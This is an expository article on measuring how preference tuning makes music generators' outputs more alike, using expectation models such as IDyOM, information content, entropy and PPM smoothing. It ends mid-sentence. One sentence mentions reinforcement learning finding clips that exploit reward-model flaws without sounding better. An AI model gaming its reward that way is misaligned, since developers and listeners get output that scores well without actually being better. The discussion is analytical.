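# Measuring homogenisation in generative model outputs with models of musical expectation

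## Preference tuning, sameness and musical expectation

Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of a generative model's outputs. Researchers have documented it mainly in language models, which give more uniform answers after preference tuning (further training on human preferences). Music psychologists have built models that estimate how surprising a listener will find each note of a piece. These models might also measure homogenisation, because if a generator's pieces have become more alike, a listener who has heard a few should find the others less surprising. Nobody appears to have published the full test, which would apply the same expectation model to a music generator's outputs from before and after preference tuning. The case for it rests on separate research on tuning, diversity and listening.

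### How a generator makes a piece

Many music generators produce a piece one event at a time. An event may be a note, with its pitch and duration, or a short code for a slice of sound. A neural network assigns a probability to every possible next event, given the events so far and any text prompt. The program draws one event at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Because the draw is random, one prompt can yield many different pieces.

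*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) calculates how many draws MusicGen, an open text-to-music model, makes per clip. MusicGen represents each fiftieth of a second with four codes, each from a table of 2,048, so a 30-second clip takes 6,000 codes. A slight shift in the probabilities therefore has thousands of chances to take effect within one clip. Diffusion models, the other large family, start from random noise and refine the whole excerpt over many steps, without using next-event probabilities.

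In initial training, a network that predicts music one event at a time learns to give high probability to the event that comes next in a large collection of music, which produces the base model. The training objective rewards imitating the collection, including its dull passages, and does not measure whether anyone enjoys the output.

### What preference tuning adds

Preference tuning produces the tuned model by training the base model further so that its outputs score higher on human preferences, or on a learned approximation of them. *MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin et al., 2024) was the first to apply preference tuning with human feedback to a music generator, and its procedure illustrates the usual stages.

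The team first collected comparisons from users of a public web page, who typed a prompt, received two 20-second clips and could award a trophy to the one they liked better. The page gave no criteria, so that the choice would reflect overall taste. After discarding cases where the user had not played both clips, the team had 300,000 comparisons.

The next stage used these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a clip and returns a single score, r. Its training assumes that a listener prefers clip A to clip B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means about 73%. On comparisons held back from training, the MusicRL reward model picked the users' favourite 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Musical taste is a noisy training target. Members of the team who judged 156 of the pairs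 themselves also agreed with the users only 60% of the time, whereas earlier researchers had put human agreement on summaries of text at 73–77%.

Reinforcement learning then changed the generator. The model produced clips for a stock of captions, the reward model scored them, and each update made the choices behind high-scoring clips more probable. No recorded music entered at this stage. Left alone, such a loop can drift a long way from the base model, and it can find clips that exploit flaws in the reward model without sounding better, a failure that Herremans and Roy (2025), in *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences*, list among the known weaknesses of the method. Developers therefore usually subtract a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and maximise

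average reward − β × KL.

If T(x) and B(x) are the probabilities that the tuned and base models give to a piece x, the KL term is the average of log(T(x)/B(x)) over pieces drawn from the tuned model. A piece that is twice as probable under the tuned model as under the base model contributes one bit. The strength β scales the penalty for moving away from the base model, so a smaller β allows more movement and β = 0 removes the penalty.

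The penalty has a precursor in music generation. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) used a pre-trained network as the prior for a second network trained by reinforcement learning. Their stated aim was to preserve both what the first network had learned from data and the diversity of its samples. Cideron and colleagues report that the musical rewards came from rules of melody writing, such as staying in key and repeating motifs. According to *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), the penalty is popular in language models for the same reason: the reward does not account for diversity, so developers add a term that might preserve some. The term limits how far a model moves from its starting point but does not directly reward variety.

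Rafailov et al. (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model and the sampling during training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes pairs of a preferred piece x⁺ and a rejected piece x⁻ and minimises

−log σ(β × [log(T(x⁺)/B(x⁺)) − log(T(x⁻)/B(x⁻))]).

Training raises the probability of the preferred piece, relative to the base model, by more than it raises that of the rejected one. As before, β sets how strongly the trained model is pulled towards the base model. Diffusion models have no convenient formula for these probabilities, so developers use a difference of denoising errors instead.

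Current systems combine the methods. The *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a song generator whose developers collected preferences on musicality, lyric accuracy and fit to the prompt, and trained reward models on them. They then ran DPO, followed by a second method that uses the reward models directly. Listeners tend to like the results of preference tuning. In MusicRL, raters preferred the version tuned on user comparisons to its base model in 74% of trials, excluding ties. The 300,000 user comparisons remain private, as Herremans and Roy note, so outsiders cannot easily check what else the tuning changed.

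### Three levels of homogenisation

The narrowest level at which outputs can homogenise is the single prompt. Cideron and colleagues observe that "upbeat workout music" could fairly mean a retro guitar solo or a technopop beat. If the base model returns both kinds over twenty attempts, and the tuned model returns only technopop beats over much the same bass line, the tuned model's outputs have homogenised. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for the equivalent in text. They drew 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended queries from each of 25 language models and measured similarity between the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one query exceeded 0.8, where 1 means identical.

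Sameness can also occur across prompts. A request for a lullaby and a request for a march might both produce music in C major, with the same phrase lengths and the same closing cadence. *SMART* (2025) tuned a generator of written notes towards an automatic rating of aesthetic quality. As a deliberate stress test, it ran the tuning for 1,000 rounds instead of 200, with β set to zero, and averaged 1,000 outputs from random prompts into a single piano roll, a grid of pitch against time. Varied pieces would have averaged to a blur, but this roll showed distinct patterns, even though the ratings had gone up.

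Different models may also produce similar outputs. If a listener asked three companies' generators for a sad ballad and each returned slow piano with the same four chords, the listener would gain little by switching between them. In text, Jiang and colleagues found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between answers from different models, and two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

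A generator that returned one fixed song for each prompt would have no variety within a prompt but might have plenty across prompts. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) analysed each stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback in language models in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. According to the summary of that work by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, the tuning reduced diversity both for single inputs and across inputs.

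These findings need a baseline, and researchers disagree about which one to use. Jiang and colleagues compared their figures with the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that answers to one prompt share a topic and a format whatever ideas they contain. When they compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, the median similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. The original same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 roughly two to three times as often, so the new baseline accounted for only some of the similarity. The content was also concentrated, with 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time, from 15 models, likening it to a river. In music, two outputs from a prompt for a sad piano ballad will likewise resemble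 each other partly because the prompt specifies the mood, instrument and genre.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) defines outputs as collapsed when they are more similar to each other, on average, than those of a chosen target. For preference tuning, the obvious target is the base model on the same prompts. Another is a reference corpus of human-made music, and outputs may count as collapsed against one target but not the other.

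Comparing only the base model with the final model attributes to preference tuning losses of diversity that happened earlier in training. Karouzos and colleagues followed two versions of the language model Olmo 3 through each stage of training after the base model. In one, supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates worked examples, removed 62% of the base model's diversity of meaning, and preference tuning with DPO removed a further 4%. In the other, the losses were 38% and 23%. Some of the loss is desirable, because outputs with mistakes add to diversity. Cideron and colleagues want diversity in melody and performance, but consistency in musicality and fit to the prompt.

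### From Meyer to statistical learning

In *Information Dynamics*, Abdallah and Plumbley trace the idea that listeners enjoy guessing ahead to the nineteenth-century critic Eduard Hanslick, who attributed much of the pleasure of music to following the composer's intentions and being sometimes right and sometimes agreeably wrong. The music theorist Leonard Meyer built a theory on this idea in 1956. According to *Effects of pitch and timing expectancy on musical emotion* (2017), Meyer held that music arouses emotion because listeners actively predict what will come next. He soon connected his theory with the new field of information theory, and others began to calculate probabilities from scores.

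Some later theorists wrote the expectations down as rules. In Eugene Narmour's 1990 model, described in *Computational Features for Symbolic Melody Analysis* (2026), a small step between two notes implies another move in the same direction, and a large leap implies a turn back. Such rules don't explain where expectations come from. Barbara Tillmann and colleagues then showed that a neural network could learn the structure of Western tonality from exposure to sequences of tones. In *MEX* (2026), Bjare, Kim and colleagues treat this result as a step in the shift from rules to learning. People also learn which sounds tend to follow which through ordinary listening, without instruction. Psychologists call this statistical learning.

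David Huron (2006) distinguished expectations formed over years of listening from those formed while hearing the current piece. A listener new to a blues song has the first kind from the start and develops the second after a verse. Marcus Pearce's Information Dynamics of Music (IDyOM, 2005), the most widely used expectation model in music cognition, has a component for each kind and combines the two into a probability for every possible next note. *An IDyOM Tutorial* (Pearce, 2015) reports that when the model is trained on suitable music, its outputs predict listeners' expectations in behavioural, physiological and brain-recording studies. Other researchers have related these outputs to liking and perceived complexity (Bono Rosselló, 2026, *GraphIDyOM*).

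### Information content and entropy

An expectation model is any model that gives, at each point in a sequence, a probability for every possible next event, as a stand-in for a listener. Two quantities follow from those probabilities. The information content (IC) of an event is

IC = −log₂ p,

where p is the probability that the model gave to the event that occurred. The unit is the bit, and each halving of the probability adds one. Linguists call the same quantity surprisal.

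Suppose a melody in C major has just reached B, and an expectation model allows four continuations. The probabilities are invented for the purpose.

| Next note | Probability | IC (bits) | Probability × IC |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A | 1/4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| G | 1/8 | 3 | 0.375 |
| D | 1/8 | 3 | 0.375 |

If the melody resolves to C, the event carries 1 bit. If it drops to G, it carries 3. The last column adds up to 1.75 bits, and this sum is the entropy, the IC to expect on average before the note arrives:

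H = −Σ p log₂ p.

Entropy measures uncertainty before an event, and IC measures surprise at the event. Four equally likely notes give an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum for four options, and a certain continuation gives 0 bits. When a listener is fairly sure of the next note but wrong, low entropy precedes high IC.

IC also adds up along a sequence, because the probability of a whole melody is the product of the probabilities of its notes, each in its context. For example, three successive notes of 1, 2 and 3 bits make a passage of 6 bits, which has a probability of 1 in 64. Temperley (2019), in *Uniform Information Density in Music*, uses this additivity to describe the information in a passage or per second. Analysts usually divide the total IC by the number of notes so that they can compare long and short pieces fairly. The average IC that one model assigns to sequences from another source,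 such as a music generator, is a cross-entropy.

All of these numbers depend on the listener as well as the music. Temperley points out that what one listener expects may surprise another, and Abdallah and Plumbley criticise earlier experimenters for labelling a tone sequence "high entropy" without taking the observer into account. An expectation model trained on Irish folk tunes and one trained on bebop would assign different values to the same solo, and both could be accurate for listeners who know the style each was trained on.

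### The question

If a tuned generator's outputs have become more alike, will an expectation model detect the change, and will it show anything that existing diversity metrics miss?

Work on text gives some reason to expect that the answer to the first half is yes. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) measures diversity by placing several responses to one prompt in a row and having a base language model predict each from those before it. When the responses share a pattern, the later ones become easy to predict. The diversity score is the surprise that remains at the last response multiplied by a measure of coherence, so that random noise does not count as diversity. For ten responses per prompt from each stage of OLMo-2-7B, the score fell at every step from the base model to supervised fine-tuning, then to DPO, then to the final round of reinforcement learning.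 A musical version would train an expectation model on all but one of a generator's pieces and measure the IC of the piece left out.

The second half is more open. Common diversity metrics count shared fragments or measure distances between embeddings, and they usually return one number for a set of outputs. An expectation model returns a value for every note, so it could in principle show where surprise has decreased, such as at the cadences or in the rhythm. Researchers have also tested its unit of measurement, IC, on listeners. However, IC is usually used to describe one piece against one listener's background, while homogenisation is a property of a collection of pieces.

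## Choosing what to measure: predictability is not the same as lack of variety

The obvious experiment would run an expectation model trained on human-made music over pieces from a base model and from its tuned version, then compare the mean IC. Fewer bits per note in the tuned model's pieces would not show that they had become more alike, because mean IC is the sum of two quantities and only one of them measures variety.

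### The two parts of mean IC

Let p(x) be the probability that a generator produces a piece x, and q(x) the probability that a fixed expectation model gives to the same piece. The IC of the piece is −log₂ q(x), which splits into two terms:

−log₂ q(x) = −log₂ p(x) + log₂(p(x)/q(x)).

Now average both sides over pieces drawn from the generator. The left side becomes the mean IC. The first term on the right becomes the generator's entropy, H(p). The second becomes a KL divergence like the one in the KL penalty, with the expectation model in place of the base model. So

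mean IC = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The entropy is the variety of the outputs. It is zero when the generator always returns the same piece, and it grows as the generator spreads its probability over more pieces. The KL term is the distance between the generator's habits and the conventions in the expectation model. It is zero when the two match and is never negative. A fall in mean IC can therefore mean less variety, a closer fit to convention, or both. (For pieces of different lengths, the identity still holds per note if analysts divide the total bits by the total number of notes. It can fail if they average the pieces' own averages.)

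Suppose that only four tunes exist, A, B, C and D, and that the expectation model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Tune A then carries 1 bit of information, B carries 2, and C and D carry 3 each. The table below compares five possible generators, with the last three columns in bits.

| Generator | A | B | C | D | Mean IC | Entropy | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the expectation model | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 |
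| Prefers rare tunes | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% | 2.63 | 1.75 | 0.88 |
| Plays only A | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Plays only D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Plays A and D | 62.5% | 0 | 0 | 37.5% | 1.75 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

Suppose the base model is the generator that matches the expectation model. If tuning makes it play only A, the mean IC drops from 1.75 to 1, and a researcher who treats low IC as a sign of sameness is right only by luck. If tuning makes it play only D, the mean IC rises to 3, and the same researcher reports more variety even though the output has none. If the tuned model plays A and D in the proportions shown, the entropy falls to about 0.95 bits but the mean IC stays at 1.75, because D's higher IC exactly offsets A's lower IC.

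Mean IC can also give a false alarm. If the base model favours rare tunes and tuning makes its output match the expectation model, mean IC falls by almost 0.9 bits with no loss of variety.

Researchers who evaluate text generators have already run into this problem. Many report generative perplexity, which is 2 raised to the mean IC per token (a word or part of a word) under a separate language model. *MAUVE* (2021) gives the same identity. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, point out that a generator gets the best possible score by always returning the sequence to which the scoring model assigns the highest probability. Such a generator scores better than a perfect copy of the scoring model, just as "only A" scores better than the matching generator in the table.

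They also built a crude generator to show that the score is easy to exploit. It cycles through the 400 most common tokens in a collection of web text, in order of frequency, and produces the same sequence every time. Its perplexity was 19.6, close to the 17.1 of human text and far better than the 35.3 of a conventional language model trained on the same collection.

*ConvergeFlow* (2026) describes the common safeguard of reporting entropy alongside perplexity. This is usually the entropy of the tokens within each text. The 400-token cycle had the highest such entropy of any generator Franca and Tong tested, because each sample contains many different words, even though every sample is the same. A musical safeguard that counted the different pitches in each piece would fail in the same way.

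### IC under a corpus-trained model

Mean IC under a model trained on a reference corpus is still worth measuring, as long as researchers read it as predictability for a listener who knows that corpus. *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* (2026) already uses mean IC this way, to measure surprise in generated melodies and harmonies, with probabilities estimated from listeners' earlier musical experience.

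A comparison of a base and a tuned model should use only the expectation model's long-term part, which learns from the corpus and stays fixed while a piece plays. The short-term part would lower the IC of any piece that repeats itself, so a low IC could reflect repetition as well as conventionality.

Some researchers use the average surprisal of generated text to measure diversity. *LLM Review* (2026), a paper on creative writing, calls it "absolute diversity". That label is defensible if the probabilities come from the model that generated the text, for reasons given below. If they come from any other model, the average also includes the KL term.

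Even the KL term, which penalises a generator for producing pieces that are rare in the corpus, adds little penalty for leaving out pieces that are common there. The "only A" generator omits three of the four tunes, yet its divergence from the expectation model is just 1 bit.

### IC given the other outputs

We can measure variety more closely by training the expectation model on all but one of the generator's pieces, computing the IC of the piece left out, and averaging over every choice of that piece. The identity still applies, but q now approximates the generator, so the KL term shrinks and the average IC is mostly entropy.

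Because the KL term cannot be negative, the measurement is an upper bound on the entropy. *Disambiguatory Signals are Stronger in Word-initial Positions* (2021) uses the same reasoning to estimate the uncertainty of successive sounds in words. A better model tightens the bound, and testing on held-out items prevents the model from relying on memorised answers.

A small sample loosens the bound, which makes a generator look more varied than it is. Suppose a simple expectation model starts with a count of one for each of the four tunes and adds one each time a tune occurs in training. If a collapsed generator always plays D, a model trained on four other outputs gives D a probability of 5/8. The left-out piece then has an IC of 0.68 bits, although the generator's true entropy is zero. With 96 other outputs, the probability rises to 97/100 and the IC falls to 0.04 bits. The figures would be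 the same for a generator that always plays A, whereas the corpus-trained model gave 1 bit for A and 3 for D.

Counting whole pieces would not work outside such a toy example. Franca and Tong note that a typical test set of 1,024 long texts contains almost no repeats. A direct count then gives an entropy of 10 bits whether the generator could have produced thousands of texts or billions. A reliable estimate needs some assumption about structure, and expectation models make one, such as that the next event depends mainly on the last few. Two different pieces can still share a bass line or a cadence, which the model can learn from one and predict in the other.

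The text-based score of Khoriaty and colleagues is the closest precedent. In one test, they collected sets of 20 responses to a request for a short piece about rain and varied the number of formats in each set, such as haiku, recipe and legal disclaimer. The scoring model's surprise at the last response, given the other 19 as context, rose steadily from 9.3 bits with one format to 77.8 bits with ten.

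They warn that the number of responses must be the same for every generator in a comparison. If there are too few, the scoring model has not yet learned what the responses share, and if there are too many, it learns to predict even varied ones.

The nearest established measure in music is the "compression distance" between two melodies, which Pearce (2018) describes in *Statistical learning and probabilistic prediction in music cognition*. IDyOM learns from one melody and then predicts the other, and the mean IC is low if the two are similar. In three studies of pop melodies and altered versions of them, this distance correlated at 0.87 to 0.94 with listeners' ratings of similarity. Using it to measure homogenisation across a generator's whole output is a proposal that still needs testing.

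The training pieces determine which level of homogenisation is measured. Training on outputs from the same prompt measures sameness within a prompt, and pooling many prompts measures sameness across them. Training on one company's generator and testing on another's would measure sameness between models. The result covers only the features that the expectation model encodes. If it encodes only pitch and duration, two pieces with the same notes count as identical even if one is for harp and the other for distorted guitar.

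### IC from the short-term model alone

Sameness within a piece is separate from sameness across pieces. A generator might write a different four-note loop for every prompt and repeat each one for three minutes. Its pieces would be dull but different from one another. Another might return the same intricate sonata movement every time, with hardly any repetition within the movement.

*Cortical activity during naturalistic music listening reflects short-range predictions* explains that IDyOM's short-term model relies only on the piece so far. The model therefore isolates repetition within a piece. GraphIDyOM, Bono Rosselló's version of the software, empties the short-term model before each piece and lets users run it without the long-term model. When the short-term model runs alone, a low mean IC indicates that the piece repeats its own patterns. Since the model starts empty, the opening notes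 of every piece have high IC, so short pieces will look less repetitive than long ones unless researchers compare equal lengths.

Franca and Tong gave two text generators, CoBit-M and ELF-B, progressively more computing steps per sample. With more steps, both generators' text improved in perplexity but became less like human text. CoBit-M's samples became more similar to one another, while individual samples from ELF-B repeated more of their own words. Average perplexity alone would not have shown this difference.

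Running the short-term model alone is an established option in music cognition research, but using it to distinguish repetitive pieces from a repetitive generator is a proposal.

### The generator's own log-probabilities

A generator that produces music event by event computes a probability for each event it chooses. If researchers use these probabilities in place of an expectation model's, p and q are the same, the KL term is zero, and the mean of −log₂ p(x) over many outputs estimates H(p). This method requires no reference corpus or second model.

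This holds only if the program draws events from exactly those probabilities. Many programs first sharpen the probabilities, or discard the unlikely options, to avoid odd outputs. The pieces then come from a different distribution, and the original log-probabilities no longer give that distribution's entropy.

In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) sampled from Llama language models after discarding the least likely tokens at each step, then calculated entropy from the remaining probabilities, rescaled to add up to one. For short outputs, they used the whole remaining distribution at every step, because an average over the sampled tokens alone can miss rare continuations.

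The branching factor is the effective number of options per token. In tuned models it was two to five times smaller than in their base models, a loss of 1 to 2.3 bits per token. At the start of a response, it could fall from 12 to 1.2. The tuned models had learned from preferences and by imitating worked examples, so the figures cover both kinds of training.

This is an established way to measure concentration in language models, and the same calculation would work for an event-by-event music generator. It has limits of its own:

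- The log-probabilities describe outputs for a given prompt, so they miss sameness across prompts.
- Where the events are codes for slices of sound, some of the entropy may lie in details that nobody can hear.
- Users of closed systems usually cannot obtain the probabilities, and diffusion models do not provide them in a convenient form.

A generator's own entropy also doesn't measure how conventional its output is. *Expressive Music Data Processing and Generation* (Liu, 2025) used low entropy to select the most stable outputs of a piano-music generator, on the theory that a strange note would make the network's predictions less certain. Liu cautions that the criterion depends on the trained network rather than on the data. A familiar passage often has several acceptable continuations, which raises its entropy, while the sequence with the lowest entropy may be an obscure one with only one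 continuation.

### Comparing two repertoires

Two expectation models used together can separate variety from convention, which a single model cannot do. Pearce used such a pair on human music to simulate listeners from different cultures. He trained one long-term model on 769 German folk songs and another on 858 Chinese folk songs, then measured the mean IC of every song under both. When he tested a model on songs from the culture it was trained on, he used only songs held out from its training.

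Each song becomes a point on a graph, with its IC under the Western model on one axis and under the Chinese model on the other. A song on the diagonal is equally predictable under both models. Pearce calls a song's distance from the diagonal its cultural distance, and its position along the diagonal is its complexity regardless of culture. One German song had a mean IC of 3.93 under the Western model and 9.39 under the Chinese one. The side of the diagonal a song fell on correctly identified its culture in 98.52% of cases, compared with 97.91% using pitch alone and 84.27% using timing alone.

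The method works because both models score the same song. Anything that makes the song intrinsically hard to predict affects both scores, and much of that effect cancels in the difference. The rhythm models in *A Probabilistic Model of Meter Perception* show what can go wrong when the models don't score the same song. The figures are mean information content (IC) from a simulation in which both training sets had the same mix of metres.

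| Training music | Tested on German rhythms | Tested on Chinese rhythms |
|---|---|---|
| German | 1.21 | 1.63 |
| Chinese | 1.32 | 1.49 |

The German rhythms were more predictable than the Chinese ones for both models, so the lower row does not show that the model trained on Chinese songs was better suited to German music. Comparing values down each column shows that each repertoire is most predictable to the model trained on it. Entropy is fixed within a column, so any difference there comes from the KL term. A researcher who runs one expectation model over base and tuned outputs is comparing values along a row, where entropy can also differ.

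The mix of metres also affected the results. When the training sets kept their natural proportions, the IC of German rhythms under the Chinese-trained model was 1.70 instead of 1.32. Base and tuned models would similarly need the same prompts, since otherwise a difference in genre could be mistaken for an effect of tuning.

For preference tuning, the proposal is to replace the two cultures with outputs from the base and tuned models, and to add the reference corpus as a third repertoire. An expectation model trained on each repertoire would then score held-out pieces from all three. Each repertoire's scores under its own model are upper bounds on its entropy and show whether variety fell. The scores under the other repertoires' models show whether the tuned model moved towards the corpus or away from it.

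Franca and Tong do nearly the same for text. They fit one compression model to human text and another to generated text, then count the extra bits each needs to encode the other's text. Their 400-token cycle, whose perplexity was close to that of human text, averaged 3.97 extra bits per byte, compared with 0.08 to 0.46 for the trained generators on the same collection.

Scoring human music with a model trained on generated music also deals with the blind spot in the KL term. If the generator has abandoned whole kinds of music, that model will assign very low probability to human examples of them. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) reports an extreme case in text, from language models trained repeatedly on generated text. In one arm of the experiment, the model became far more certain, with the effective number of options per token falling from 26.3 to 2.4, but it also became far worse at predicting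 human text, with perplexity rising from 50.3 to 2,189.

### Why the mean is not enough

Averaging IC discards most of the note-by-note detail. Two phrases with ICs of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1, 1, 1, 5 have the same mean, but a listener would find the first mildly interesting throughout and be jolted by the end of the second. If tuning a model removed such jolts but kept the average, the spread of IC within each piece would reveal the change. A small spread isn't necessarily a defect, though. *Modeling Musical Structure with Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) cites evidence that composers themselves may keep the density of information fairly constant.

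The order of the IC values also matters. In a Bach chorale that Pearce analyses, IC falls towards the last note of each phrase and jumps at the first note of the next. It also declines when a passage returns, and *Modeling Musical Structure with Artificial Neural Networks* suggests checking whether generated music has a plausible course of IC over time. For homogenisation, it is useful to compare the IC curves of different outputs. If IC falls at bar four and rises at bar nine in all of a tuned model's pieces, they share a plan even when their notes differ. This comparison needs a baseline because some shapes are common to most generated sequences. For example, Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor often declines as a text goes on, in both base and tuned models.

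Abdallah and Plumbley argue more broadly for following information over time. A sequence can be uninteresting because it is utterly predictable or because it is utterly random, and mean IC places these two cases at opposite ends of its scale. They propose another measure, the predictive information rate, which is how much each new event adds, on average, to what a listener can predict. It is low at both extremes and highest for sequences in between.

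Finally, the spread of mean IC across pieces can show narrowing that the overall average misses. A base model's outputs might range from very plain to very strange, while the tuned model's all sit at the same level with the same overall average. But outputs can become less varied without the spread falling. In the four-tune example, moving from the matching generator to the mix of A and D almost halves the entropy, but the standard deviation of IC across outputs rises from 0.83 to 0.97 bits. A small spread also does not show that pieces are alike, because they can be equally surprising and have nothing else in common. Khoriaty and colleagues calculated a similar spread for sets of text, with GPT-2 as the scoring model. It was 0.08 for a set containing five distinct kinds of coherent text and 0.06 for a set of paraphrases of one text.

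## Building the expectation model: IDyOM step by step

Most of the measurements discussed so far need q(x), the probability that an expectation model gives to a piece. IDyOM calculates this one note at a time. It turns the melody into sequences of symbols, looks up what followed the latest symbols in music it has already processed, and combines the results of several look-ups into one probability for each possible next note. Pearce (2005), in *The construction and evaluation of statistical models of melodic structure*, tested alternatives at most of these steps because theory does not determine which is best. The choice matters here because some alternatives can make a generator look more or less repetitive than it is.

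### Encoding the notes

IDyOM takes a melody as a list of notes, each with a pitch, a starting time and a duration. It counts discrete symbols, so it cannot work directly on a recording. Pitch is a whole number, where middle C is 60 and each semitone above it adds one.

The scheme for describing notes comes from the computer scientists Darrell Conklin and Ian Witten, who published it in 1995 under the name "multiple viewpoints". A viewpoint is a function that takes the melody so far and returns one feature of the latest note. Basic viewpoints, such as pitch and duration, come straight from the score. Derived viewpoints need a calculation. Interval is the distance in semitones from the previous note, contour keeps only the direction of that movement, and scale degree is the distance in semitones above the keynote, ignoring octaves. The first seven notes of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" in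 C major look like this:

| Viewpoint | C | C | G | G | A | A | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 60 | 60 | 67 | 67 | 69 | 69 | 67 |
| Interval | – | 0 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Contour | – | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scale degree | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 7 |

The pitch row changes if a singer starts on a different note, but the interval row stays the same. Rhythm can be represented in a similar way, so that it stays the same at any tempo. *Computational Features for Symbolic Melody Analysis* gives the opening of "Happy Birthday" as gaps of 0.75, 0.25, 1, 1 and 1 between the starts of successive notes. Dividing each gap by the one before it gives 1/3, 4, 1 and 1.

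A linked viewpoint joins two features into one symbol. In the table, the melody reaches G once by a leap of seven semitones and once by a step down of two. A viewpoint that links interval with scale degree records these as (7, 7) and (−2, 7), so the model can learn that different notes tend to follow them. Sears, Pearce and colleagues (2017), in *Simulating melodic and harmonic expectations for tonal cadences using probabilistic models*, point out that formulas such as cadences consist of features that occur together, and that separate viewpoints miss this relationship.

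IDyOM can learn from one viewpoint and predict another. If the current pitch is 60 and the interval viewpoint gives a probability of 0.3 to a rise of two semitones, IDyOM assigns that 0.3 to pitch 62. Contour is less specific. "Up" fits every higher pitch, so IDyOM divides its probability equally among them. To include rhythm, analysts can either predict pitch and duration separately and multiply the probabilities, which is equivalent to adding the two ICs, or treat each pair of pitch and duration as a single symbol.

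### Counting continuations

A context is the run of symbols just before the note to be predicted, and its length is called its order. During training, IDyOM counts how often each symbol follows each context in the corpus, for contexts of several lengths. The simplest estimate of a symbol's probability is the proportion of times it followed the context. If a pair of notes occurred 20 times and A followed it five times, the estimated probability of A after that pair is 1/4.

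Proportions are poor estimates of probability when the context is long. Five notes of context give a more specific prediction than one, but a particular five-note sequence may occur only once in the corpus, or never. Any note that has not yet followed the context would get a probability of zero and therefore an infinite IC, and one such note would make the mean IC of a whole collection infinite.

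### Blending long and short contexts

IDyOM's remedy is Prediction by Partial Matching (PPM), a data compression method that John Cleary and Ian Witten introduced in 1984. PPM sets aside part of the probability in each context and shares it out according to what happened after shorter contexts. The part set aside is the escape probability, and there are several formulas for it. The usual choice in IDyOM is escape method C. Let n(x|c) be the number of times that x followed context c, N(c) the total number of continuations of c, and t(c) the number of different symbols among them. Then

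α(x|c) = n(x|c) / (N(c) + t(c))

γ(c) = t(c) / (N(c) + t(c))

P(x|c) = α(x|c) + γ(c) × P(x|c′),

where γ(c) is the escape probability and c′ is the context without its oldest symbol. The last formula refers to itself, so IDyOM applies it to shorter and shorter contexts. When no context is left, it gives every symbol an equal chance.

Suppose the note C followed a context three times and E followed it once. With four continuations of two kinds, C gets 3/6, E gets 1/6, and the remaining 2/6 goes to the shorter contexts. If those contexts give C a probability of 0.4, E 0.2 and F 0.1, the blended probabilities are as follows.

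| Next note | From this context | From shorter contexts | Total | IC (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 3/6 | 2/6 × 0.4 | 0.633 | 0.66 |
| E | 1/6 | 2/6 × 0.2 | 0.233 | 2.10 |
| F | 0 | 2/6 × 0.1 | 0.033 | 4.9 |

The other notes share the remaining 0.1. F has never followed this context, but its IC is finite because it has followed shorter ones.

The escape probability depends on how varied the continuations have been. If the same note followed a context ten times, method C sets the escape probability to 1/11. If ten different notes followed it, the escape probability is 10/20. This suits measuring homogenisation, because when a context leads to the same note in nine training outputs, that note has a probability of at least 9/10 in a tenth output, and so an information content of at most 0.15 bits.

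This blending is called interpolation. The original version of PPM used shorter contexts only for notes that had not yet followed the longer one. In the example, C would keep its 3/6 and have an IC of 1 bit. The 2/6 would all go to notes other than C and E. If those notes shared it in proportion to their probabilities in the shorter contexts, F would have a probability of about 0.083 and an IC of 3.6 bits. Pearce found that interpolation consistently improved predictions in the long-term model.

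The escape formula also affects the result. With the same counts, the five methods that Pearce compared divide the probability like this:

| Escape method | C | E | Passed to shorter contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| B | 2/4 | 0 | 2/4 |
| C | 3/6 | 1/6 | 2/6 |
| D | 5/8 | 1/8 | 2/8 |
| AX | 3/6 | 1/6 | 2/6 |

Method B disregards the first occurrence of any continuation, so E gets no probability from this context. Method AX bases the escape probability on how many continuations have occurred exactly once, and here it gives the same result as method C. In Pearce's tests on eight collections of melodies, A and B did poorly. C was usually the best, though AX did well in the short-term model, which has very little data.

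### Merging the two memories

IDyOM runs this procedure twice for each note, once with a long-term model, which uses counts from the corpus, and once with a short-term model, which uses counts from the current piece alone. Each model gives a probability for every possible note. IDyOM then combines the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to the model whose prediction is more certain for that note.

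It measures certainty by relative entropy, r, which is the entropy of a model's prediction divided by the highest entropy possible for that number of symbols. (In information theory, "relative entropy" usually means the KL divergence, which is a different quantity.) A value of 1 means that the model finds every continuation equally likely. The weight of the long-term model is

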